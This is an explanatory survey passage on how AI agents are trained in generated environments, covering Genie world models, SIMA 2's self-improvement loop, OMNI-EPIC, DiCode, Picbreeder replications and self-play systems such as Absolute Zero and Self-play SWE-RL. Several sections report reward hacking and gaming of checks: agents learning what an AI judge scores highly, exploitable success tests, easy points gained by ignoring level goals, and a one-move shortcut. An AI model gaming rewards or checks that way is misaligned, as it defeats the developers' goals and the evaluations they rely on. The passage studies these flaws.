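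This rule covers many kinds of problems. The task is walking if the green shape is part of a jointed body and the blue one is far away, and grasping or throwing if the green shape is a loose ball and the motors drive an arm. The researchers generated tens of millions of levels at random and chose which ones to train on using sampling for learnability, Rutherford and colleagues' method.

The researchers then tested the agent on 74 levels designed by people, including versions of well-known control problems. The agent solved some of these without further training, although it had never seen a human-designed level. Fine-tuning it on a particular level worked much better than training an agent from scratch on that level, and the fine-tuned agent solved some levels on which the one trained from scratch failed completely.

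The fine-tuning result matters more for the designer's workload. An engineer who needs a robot to do one thing could start from an agent trained on many random machines, and might not have to build the careful sequence of easier tasks that POET's hardest terrains seemed to require. But the pretraining used far more simulation than a single task would, so it is worthwhile only if many tasks share it.

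Kinetix also shows how much generalization depends on the choice of task space. Its hand-made levels use the same parts and follow the same rule as the random ones, so nothing in the training would help with a task that depends on reading a sign. One way to widen the space is to have a language model write environments as code. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SPADE* that this beat the strongest fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight held-out benchmarks.

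### Worlds without a game engine

Another way is to stop programming the world altogether. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what comes next:

next image ~ P( image | earlier images, actions so far, description )

The agent presses a key, the network draws the next image, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that there is no underlying game engine. If the agent bumps into a ball, the ball rolls because the network predicts that it will. The article credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the idea.

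Early world models imitated one game or a few. Google DeepMind's Genie models instead produce a new world from a prompt. Genie 2 turns a single image into a playable 3D environment, and Google DeepMind (2024) said its purpose was to supply unlimited training environments for agents. Genie 3 followed in 2025. It runs at 24 frames per second and its worlds stay consistent for minutes, according to *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS keynote.

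*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on 27 October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. It became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can change the weather or add a character by typing while the world is running.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes several limits that matter for training agents. The model supports around a minute of continuous interaction, details and objects can drift over time, interactions among several independent agents are difficult to model, and text is often legible only if it was in the original description. The page lists worlds where agents can learn new skills as a future application, but it also describes an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4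 as captions while the simulation runs.

In 2019, Clune called for a space that could contain any environment, and suggested a neural network that predicts the next state as one way to build it. Genie is a large step towards this because it can generate the door that POET's settings could not describe, as well as a street or a coral reef. It is still some way from "any environment" because an agent has only a minute to act, and the object it is looking for may change shape when the agent looks away.

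A learned world also makes rewards harder to define. XLand's program stores the exact position of the purple sphere, so it can check whether the agent is near it. Genie produces only pictures and sound, so something has to judge from those whether the agent succeeded, and that judge may again be unreliable.

### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used this arrangement in *SIMA 2*. SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that plays 3D games. Its inputs are the screen image and instructions in words, and its outputs are key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data.

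The agent's basic training relied heavily on people. It covered ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Most of the data by volume came from human play, some of it by pairs in which one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly began with paid participants exploring a game from a random starting point and suggesting things to do there. The team kept the tasks that a person could finish in time. Without this training, a small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and a larger one on only 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts.

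The team then tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. SIMA 2 had not trained on either game. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor had managed two. It beat its predecessor by more than 10 points in both games.

The team also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of the Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the performance of a first-time human player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places. ASKA is the better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, because it only became available in June 2024, while Gemini was presumably trained on the large amount of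 writing about Minecraft online.

So far, people had set the tasks. For *self-improvement*, Gemini took over two of the designer's jobs:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

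The team first kept the tasks fixed to see whether steps 2 to 4 worked on their own. In ASKA, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can beat experienced players on this measure without being better at ASKA. The same kind of model judged both the training and the final attempts, so some of the gain may come from learning what such a judge scores highly. The scoring guide also gives credit for avoiding unnecessary actions, which might lower the score of a person who looks around on the way.

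The experiment in which Gemini set the tasks was checked more independently. The task-setting model could target the agent's weak skills. For example, the agent had trouble with ASKA's unusual crafting menu, and the model kept assigning it crafting tasks until it learned. Afterwards, people instructed the agent step by step through the game's own sequence of technologies. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within the one-hour limit. A generous judge can't explain this result, because whether a shelter exists in the game isn't a matter of judgment.

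Finally, the team ran the cycle in worlds generated by Genie 3 rather than programmed by people. The agent trained on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in very different-looking natural landscapes and included walking to a red mushroom. However, the tasks were mainly about navigation, and Gemini was again the judge.

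People also influenced the self-improvement stage. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. They told the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting and building. They also chose the game, ASKA, whose designers had already arranged it so that one achievement leads to the next. Burda and colleagues suspected that their curious agents benefited from similar design in Atari games.

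Learning to act also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. Compared with the Gemini model it started from, its score fell by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The paper calls these losses minor, but the last two seem too large for that description.

### "A big mistake"

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this whole approach is misguided. He has set up Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast interview, summarizes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that the agent has to keep correcting from its own experience. They call synthetic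 data "a big mistake".

A simulated kitchen leaves out most of what can happen in a real one, so an agent trained there will eventually encounter something the simulation didn't include. An agent can still learn useful things about the world from an incomplete simulation, and the transfer results partly show how much of that learning carries over.

| System | What varied in training | What was new in the test | What stayed the same |
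|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | The layout of levels | Other layouts | The game, its reward and its controls |
| XLand | Layouts, goals, other players | Hand-written games | The physics, the objects, the list of conditions |
| AdA | The same, plus hidden rules | Hand-written tasks with unfamiliar rules | The physics, the objects, the types of rule |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors | Hand-made levels | Two-dimensional physics, one goal |
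| SIMA 2 | Ten environments built by people | Two further games, generated photorealistic worlds | A screen, a keyboard and a mouse |

The tests lower in the table are generally further from the training, and the agents still do far better than they would without it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that practice in artificial worlds is worthless anywhere else. But every test took place inside a computer, so none of them shows how the agents would perform in a physical setting such as a real kitchen. Even Genie's most realistic street is a product of the kind of simplification that worries Sutton and Javed.

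Robots provide more direct evidence. Engineers routinely train walking robots in simulation and then run the same policy on a real machine, although walking depends on a fairly small part of the world's complexity. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects the rest of robotics to adopt simulation too, with large-scale imitation of human demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning in traditional simulators built to match real scenes. This forecast is almost the opposite of Sutton and Javed's.

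Their case that agents need to keep learning is much stronger, and SIMA 2 is some of the best evidence for it. After training in ten environments, the agent could complete fewer than a quarter of the fixed tasks in ASKA. It learned to complete the rest by practising in ASKA itself. XLand's agent likewise improved drastically after half an hour of training on a new task. AdA adapts without changing its weights, but the adaptation lasts only as long as its memory of the task. The SIMA Team cites an essay by Sutton and David Silver when explaining why agents should learn by interacting with their surroundings, so the two camps disagree less about this than the phrase "big mistake" suggests.

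Researchers disagree about whether learning should start in simulation or in the real world. SIMA 2 could fail any number of times in the game ASKA, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. A robot that learns entirely from real experience has to make its early mistakes with real objects, which it may break. A fair comparison would give two robots the same amount of real practice, but train only one of them on generated tasks first. The XLand and Kinetix studies made this comparison in simulation, and in both, the agent first trained on generated tasks learned tasks on which the other failed.

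## Can a foundation model decide what is interesting and write the environment?

People specified the objects, physics and types of goal in XLand and Kinetix. A generator with fewer limits could find more tasks that are useful, but also far more that are useless. For example, a kitchen robot that has learned to lay a table could learn to lay it with the fork one centimetre further left, then two. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a teacher that follows learning progress could keep choosing such tasks forever. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *OMNI* and consider the inability to tell interesting tasks from merely learnable ones an Achilles heel of open-endedness research.

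Novelty search doesn't solve the problem, because a person still has to choose which differences count. Zhang, Stanley, Clune and their colleagues expect any other formula for interestingness to fail too. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They propose asking a *foundation model* instead, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many purposes. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may have learned to tell the difference.

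### Asking a language model what is worth learning

OMNI first measures learning progress on each task, as the gap between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. It then gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to assess. The model labels each of these interesting or boring, and the label changes how often the agent practises the task:

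Sampling weight = learning progress × 1 (if interesting) or × 0.001 (if boring)

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers labelled 15 of the game's tasks interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

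| Environment | Tasks available | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen | No limit | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks even when boring tasks were included in the count, presumably because learning to make a stone pickaxe also gives an agent plenty of practice at collecting wood.

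But the researchers had made the boring tasks themselves, mostly by changing a number, and a language model should spot those easily. A version with the correct labels built in did about as well as OMNI. In two further experiments, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or rewordings of them ("gather wood"), and OMNI again beat learning progress alone. These results show that a language model can apply a distinction people have already drawn. OMNI's experiments did not test whether it can pick the most worthwhile of a thousand sensible tasks, which would be harder.

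In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. The two competing methods used random strings of up to ten conditions, most of which were too hard for the agent. GPT-4's tasks were both easier and more sensible, so the difference between 13 and 2 doesn't show how much interestingness contributed. The checks could also be loose. For "slice the potato with the knife", the code checked that the agent saw the potato, then saw the knife, and that the potato was then sliced, but it didn't check that the agent used the knife.

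Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method eventually. If someone trained a task generator to maximize the scores from the model that judges interestingness, the generator would probably learn to produce tasks that the model wrongly rates as interesting. They suggest correcting the model with new human ratings, which would mean people doing some of the work again.

### A task space without limits

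Clune calls a generator *Darwin complete* if it can create any possible learning environment. Faldor and colleagues propose using general-purpose code to achieve this. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, so in principle a Python program can describe any environment that a computer can simulate.

The drawback is that almost everything in such a space is worthless. Faldor and colleagues therefore combine code with OMNI's judgements of interest. Their system, OMNI-EPIC, repeats six steps:

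1. **Consult the archive.** The program picks an earlier task at random and retrieves the tasks most like it, five that robots have learned and five at which they have failed.
2. **Propose a task.** A language model reads these examples and describes a new task in English, aiming for one that is both learnable and interesting.
3. **Write the environment.** The model turns the description into code for the world, the reward, the end of an episode and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
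4. **Check for interest.** A second model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little.
5. **Train a robot.** The robot starts with the policy from the most similar solved task and practises for two million steps.
6. **Detect success.** The program runs the success test. If the robot has failed, the model can revise the environment, for example by simplifying the world. A task that still defeats the robot goes into the archive as a failure.

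The success test measures fitness and is separate from the reward. The robot never trains on this test, so it has less opportunity to exploit the test's flaws.

The archive gives OMNI-EPIC the same kind of stepping stones that POET has. In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The language model then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot that started from the policy learned on the moving segments learned to cross it.

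### What OMNI-EPIC produced

The longest run generated 200 tasks, but no robot trained on any of them, and the program treated each one as solved. The tasks progressed from three simple starting ones to football against a moving goalkeeper, sorting parcels from a conveyor belt and clearing tables in a busy restaurant.

Some of these tasks, such as stacking dishes or carrying a ball home, were impossible for the robot. It was modelled on R2-D2 and could only wait, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. The run therefore shows how varied the model's ideas were, but gives little evidence of how many of them a robot could have learned.

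Faldor and colleagues also did five short runs with training. In the one they describe most fully, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the interestingness check rejected one. Over 25 tasks, robots that started from an earlier policy had a median success rate of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch. Robots learned far fewer tasks when parts of the system were left out. They learned five when the model was given randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones, seven when it was given no failures, and none when its instructions did not mention learnability.

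To measure progress, the researchers extended ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of environments that are both new and solved. In their version, a foundation model also had to judge a task interesting compared with earlier ones. The count rose throughout the runs, and every task the robots learned met this extra condition. That is weak evidence that the tasks were interesting, because a foundation model had already screened them before training.

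Fifty participants watched videos and judged whether the robot had done what the task description asked. They agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time, which is low for a yes-or-no question. They did not rate how interesting the tasks were.

Flaws in the published code could explain some of it. In one task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success test only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, so driving into the side of the wall would count. In another, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. One term of the reward is supposed to measure the cube's distance from the zone but measures the robot's instead. The robot could collect that part of the reward by driving into the zone without the cube and staying there.

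OMNI-EPIC used two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Current models write much more reliable code, but better models would not remove the system's other limits as easily. Each robot specialised in one task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether its skills carried over to other tasks. All the environments ran in one physics simulator, so the system was not Darwin complete. The researchers suggest letting it download other simulators or write its own.

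### Practice levels for a survival game

Interestingness matters less when people have already decided what the agent should eventually be able to do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to prepare an agent for one difficult game, Craftax, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and fights through a series of underground floors. In the paper's system, DiCode, the model writes practice levels as programs that run on the game's own engine. A level can give the agent supplies, change how monsters fight or set a goal such as making iron armour.

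DiCode builds each new level on an older one, its parent. It looks for parents that the agent passes at least half the time but whose existing variations have all proved too hard. Among these, it favours those with high learnability. DiCode gives the language model the parent's description and the agent's success rates on the parent and in the real game. One early level supplied ready-made workstations and extra materials for making iron armour. Once the agent could manage that level, the model wrote a version without this help.

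The agent collects the game's normal rewards while it practises, which caused a problem. It could ignore a level's goal and earn easy points by eating and gathering. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal:

Bonus = max(d, 2R)

R is the agent's latest average score in the real game, and d is a fixed minimum. The bonus grows with the agent's ability, so the goal remains the most valuable thing in the level.

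Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds after two billion steps. The table shows scores averaged over eight runs for the full system and five for each reduced version.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion) | 44.38 |
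| Language model sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Strongest competing method | 41.59 |
| Language model knows nothing about the agent's progress | 41.12 |

DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best competing method. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated either.

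The strongest competitor was the same agent trained on the ordinary game without a curriculum. PLR and sampling for learnability did no better, but they could only choose among terrain layouts, whereas DiCode could give the agent a sword. The comparison therefore partly measures what each method was allowed to change. The reduced versions of DiCode are more informative. The language model helped little when it could not alter the world, and not at all when it had no information about the agent. Mitsides and colleagues did not test practice levels written by an expert player with the same tools, so it is unclear whether the model did better than a human designer would have.

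### Agents written as code

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both the environments and the agents. GPT-5.2 writes a level as a Python program, then a policy that can solve it, then a harder level, and so on. The policies are ordinary code, with no neural network to train. The researchers tried this on grid mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving.

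A policy written for the latest level may fail on earlier ones. COvolve therefore keeps every policy, measures its success rate on every level, and draws one at random at the start of each episode. It chooses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to make the worst result as good as possible:

p* = the mixture that maximises the lowest value, over all levels j, of p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + …

Here mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i on level j. Suppose an old policy succeeds 100% of the time on level 1 and 20% on level 2, while a new one succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. The new policy's worst result is 40%, but using the old policy for a third of episodes and the new one for the rest gives 60% on both levels. GPT-5.2 then writes a level on which this mixture does badly.

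The mixture maintained its performance on earlier levels better than the latest policy did, but both had perfect scores on three standard mazes outside the training set. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 and the latest policy 0.62, but with only two runs of each, that difference could easily be chance. Choosing among all the policies with equal probability scored only 0.13, so the mixture's weights clearly mattered.

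Rewarding the level writer for making the agent fail would normally lead to impossible levels, as it did for the minimax teacher in the maze experiments. Sygkounas and colleagues prevented this with hand-written functions that guarantee each level has a solution. They wrote a separate set of functions for each of the three domains, so a new domain would need its own.

| System | What the foundation model decided | What people fixed |
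|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Which tasks are interesting; in the kitchen, also the tasks and success tests | The environments, the actions, most of the task lists |
| OMNI-EPIC | The task, the world, the reward, the success test | The simulator, the robot, three starting tasks, rules in the instructions |
| DiCode | The conditions, rules and goal of each practice level | The game and its rewards, the possible goals, the first levels |
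| COvolve | The levels and the policies | The simulators, what counts as success, the checks that levels are solvable |

### Picbreeder without people

None of these experiments compared a model's judgements of what is interesting with people's choices over a long search. Picbreeder makes that comparison possible, though for pictures rather than training tasks. On the website, which ran from 2008 until about 2016, visitors saw a grid of images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new grid of slightly altered offspring. They could repeat this as often as they liked, then publish an image for others to continue from. Each image came from a small neural network that turned a position into a colour, much as Enhanced POET's networks turned a position into a height. Nobody set a goal, yet visitors found recognisable faces, animals and vehicles. One lineage of published images went from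 a face to an eye, then to a frog, then to a car.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with a vision-language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model looked at 100 images from the shared archive and either chose one to continue from or started from scratch. It then bred images for 20 generations and published one. Other copies of the model rated the results. The researchers ran every version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run, and used 9,758 images that people had published on the original site for comparison.

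*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the work, describes the agents as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But the model's instructions were to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", and they specified how often it should work in grey. Human visitors to the original Picbreeder site, by contrast, could pursue whatever interested them.

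The researchers measured recall and coverage, and higher is better for both. *Recall* is how closely the archive's best match resembles each of 1,824 everyday nouns. *Coverage* is how varied the archive is, either in appearance or in the meaning of one-sentence captions.

| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Coverage of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
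| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, a quarter of choices made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The standard version closed most of the gap in recall between random choice and people, but its coverage was hardly better than that of random choice. The model could pick out a promising shape and refine it, but it kept returning to the same shapes, and its archives contained dozens of near-identical foxes and fishbones. One of its car images evolved from a bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, so most of the steps stayed within one theme.

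Giving the model more memory did not reliably help. With no memory of earlier steps in the session, it published many duplicates. With memory of one earlier step it did much better, but with ten it kept choosing images of the tops of drinks cans. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the researchers' interactive account, shows one such run in which every image on the top-rated list was a can lid that the model had given a perfect score of 5. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose mushrooms especially often.

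The most successful change was giving the agents personalities. A language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as a person searching for the exact yellow of a lemon rind, and each session began with one chosen at random. With only ten personalities, agents tended to settle into separate parts of the archive. One that was looking for the red of terracotta published a series of almost identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent was less likely to find an image that already suited its taste, so it had to start from something unfamiliar. Coverage of meanings then slightly exceeded the level humans had reached.

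That last result is less impressive than it looks. Between 10% and 20% of the images in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret, and the other versions produced almost none of these. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which trigger a strong response in a neural network but mean nothing to a person. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the captions used to measure the range of meanings the images covered. If it described one meaningless pattern as a cathedral and another as a fingerprint, the archive would seem more varied than it was. The researchers suggest checking whether the model captions the same pattern consistently, but have not yet done so.

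### From pictures to training tasks

Image breeding tests one part of a task designer's judgement, which is noticing that an unplanned result is worth pursuing. Task generators could well tend to return to favourites too. OMNI-EPIC's comparison of new tasks with similar ones in the archive is a sensible precaution, since the Picbreeder agents produced the most duplicates when they could not see what they had just done.

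Other findings from Picbreeder may not carry over to tasks. Unlike a picture, which is finished once someone publishes it, a task is useful only if an agent learns from it. Near-duplicates add little to a picture archive, but agents in Procgen needed thousands of similar levels to stop memorising them. Training also provides a check that Picbreeder lacked, because a nonsensical task will often fail to run or prove impossible to learn. This check is only as reliable as the success test, as the task with the box and the wall shows.

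Picbreeder also can't show that people are good at choosing training tasks. Its visitors chose images they liked, and a task that looks dull to a person might teach an agent something it needs later. A more direct experiment would let people and a foundation model choose from the same pool of generated tasks, train identical agents on each selection, and compare them on tasks that none of the agents had seen.

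## Can language models improve on tasks they set themselves?

In OMNI-EPIC and DiCode, language models wrote tasks for a separate agent, and training updated only the agent. Some newer systems use reinforcement learning to train both the *proposer*, which sets tasks, and the *solver*, which attempts them. One language model, or two copies of it, fills both roles.

The idea is older than language models. Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013), a proposal for a single system that keeps modifying itself and inventing tasks at the limit of its abilities. In asymmetric self-play (2017), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues split the work between two agents, one of which sets tasks for the other.

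A language model can both set tasks and solve them because tasks and answers are both text. But a model that writes its own questions and marks its own answers may train itself to repeat its mistakes. These systems therefore need a way to decide which answers are correct, and the method they use largely determines what kinds of task they can set.

### Puzzles that Python can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the Python programming language to check the model's work. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, the program might square a number and add 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 10. There are three kinds of puzzle, depending on which part is hidden.

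- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 10.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Both 3 and −3 are correct, because either one produces 10.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Other pairs, which it has not seen, test whether the program works in general.

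A round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
3. The solver attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks each answer.
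4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

Python computes the right answer to each puzzle, so the proposer doesn't need to have it. The model can therefore set puzzles that it often gets wrong.

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid puzzle is

r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1; otherwise r = 1 − p

If the solver attempts each puzzle eight times, a puzzle it solves once earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times earns 0.5. Learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, would be higher for the second puzzle, but this reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the solver can occasionally solve.

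Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

In Absolute Zero's main result, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in coding raised its average over mathematics and coding benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable earlier system, which started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 and trained on 57,000 curated questions, reached 48.6. From that same ordinary version, Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8. On Meta's Llama 3.1, it gained 3.2 points, while an existing method that used curated questions gained 4.5. So the experiments don't show that self-set puzzles are better than human ones in general.

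The skills carried over to a different kind of problem. The coding model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code puzzles. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the result matters now mainly as an early demonstration.

### Questions without a stored answer

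Running a program can't check the answer to every question. R-Zero, another system from 2025, separately trains two copies of a language model, the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger generates reasoning questions without verified answers, and the Solver answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, and the Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers disagree.

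Disagreement among the Solver's answers may mean that a question is at the right level, but it can also result from bad wording. The vote can reward a mistake that the answers share, which Absolute Zero would have detected by running Python.

Training on voted answers helped at first, as R-Zero's scores in the J-Zero experiments showed. According to Liu and colleagues, R-Zero's developers found that two separate models worked better than one model filling both roles, but that progress levelled off after a few rounds.

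### Planting bugs in real software

Python is a reliable check, but a model can learn only so much from it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who interacted only with Python could master the language without learning what large software projects contain. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore works on real projects. Its only input is a packaged copy of each project, with the source code and the libraries needed to run it. The system receives no list of known problems and no instructions for running the project's tests.

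One model plays both roles:

1. **Plant a bug.** The proposer explores the project, selects some of its tests and works out how to run them. It then deletes code or restores an older version of it, so that some tests fail.
2. **Hide the bug.** The proposer removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. **Check the bug.** A program confirms that enough tests passed before the change and that enough fail after it. It also restores each altered file in turn. At least one failing test must then pass, which shows that the file really contributes to the bug.
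4. **Repair the bug.** The solver receives the damaged project and the missing tests. The system has erased the project's history, so the solver can't look up the original code. A repair succeeds if all the tests pass.
5. **Reuse failures.** A failed repair leaves the project broken in a new way, which becomes a further exercise.

If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

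r = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts, 0.1 for one that it repairs four times, and −0.35 for one that it repairs six times. In practice, the best target is a success rate of about 20%. If a bug is much harder than that, all eight attempts are likely to fail, and the proposer receives the penalty for an impossible bug.

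Self-play SWE-RL raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score over its starting point by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects using human-written or human-curated issue descriptions, along with their tests. The self-play model scored higher than this version on both benchmarks throughout training. This is surprising because the benchmarks describe problems in English, while the self-play solver had practised only on problems specified by tests.

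When the researchers rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks and ignored the success rate, the results were almost as good as with the carefully designed reward. They suspect that the proposer can learn too little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), the proposer writes optimization problems, such as planning a supply chain at the lowest cost, and specialised software computes the correct answers. A more specific reward, based on features of a problem's structure such as how many constraints share variables, worked better than rewarding a target success rate.

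Human instructions had a clearer effect in Self-play SWE-RL. When the researchers simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to remove large pieces of code led to better training, and adding instructions to undo past changes worked best. A solver that practised on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs improved less than one that received new bugs throughout training.

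People contributed more to this system than its short list of inputs suggests. The proposer looks for tests that the project already contains, and restoring those tests defines a successful repair, so programmers had already written most of the verifier. The researchers also tried having the model describe its bugs in English, but the descriptions tended to copy the tests, contradict themselves or all follow the same pattern.

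### A model that writes whole environments

SPADE, from August 2026, gives the proposer much more to design. As in OMNI-EPIC, it writes a complete environment as a Python program, including the rules and the reward. The same language model acts as *designer* and *agent*. A typical cycle goes as follows:

1. The designer reads a document drawn at random from a collection of 15,000 texts on mathematics and science. It also sees earlier environments that proved useful. It then writes a game that exercises one of six skills, such as logical deduction or spatial reasoning.
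2. A program starts the game and tries a few actions, discarding it if it crashes.
3. The model reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the key idea but must not give the exact answer.
4. The agent plays the game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model for both roles, and the designer writes a new set of 24 games.

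The comparison with and without the hint gives an estimate of regret:

Regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

PAIRED estimated regret by training a second agent, whereas SPADE compares the same agent's performance with and without a hint. As before, the estimate is close to zero both for games the agent has mastered and for impossible ones, where no hint can help.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this arrangement, an equilibrium is possible only if the agent, without hints, plays every game as well as it can. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the agent's score to the best achievable level. Real hints are less reliable and sometimes misled the smaller models.

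### A dispute over a car

One of the first games in the main run came from a web post by someone who owned a car jointly with their elderly grandfather. In the game, the player owes $12,000 on a car worth $6,000, and an aunt is threatening to take the car when the grandfather dies. The goal is to become the sole owner, and the player can take actions such as checking the loan documents, consulting a lawyer or asking the grandfather to transfer ownership.

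The published code contains a shortcut that lets a player win in one move. If the player asks the grandfather to transfer ownership, the program always records the transfer, regardless of what is in his will, and ends the game with full reward. The designer's instructions required a game that takes several moves, but the automatic check only tested whether the program ran.

The designer's reward makes such a game unprofitable once the agent finds the shortcut. It combines two scores:

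Designer's reward = 0.6 × difficulty score + 0.4 × hint score

The difficulty score is 1 if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint. The score falls steadily outside that range, reaching 0 at 15% and 85%. The hint score is the regret divided by 0.15, limited to the range 0 to 1.

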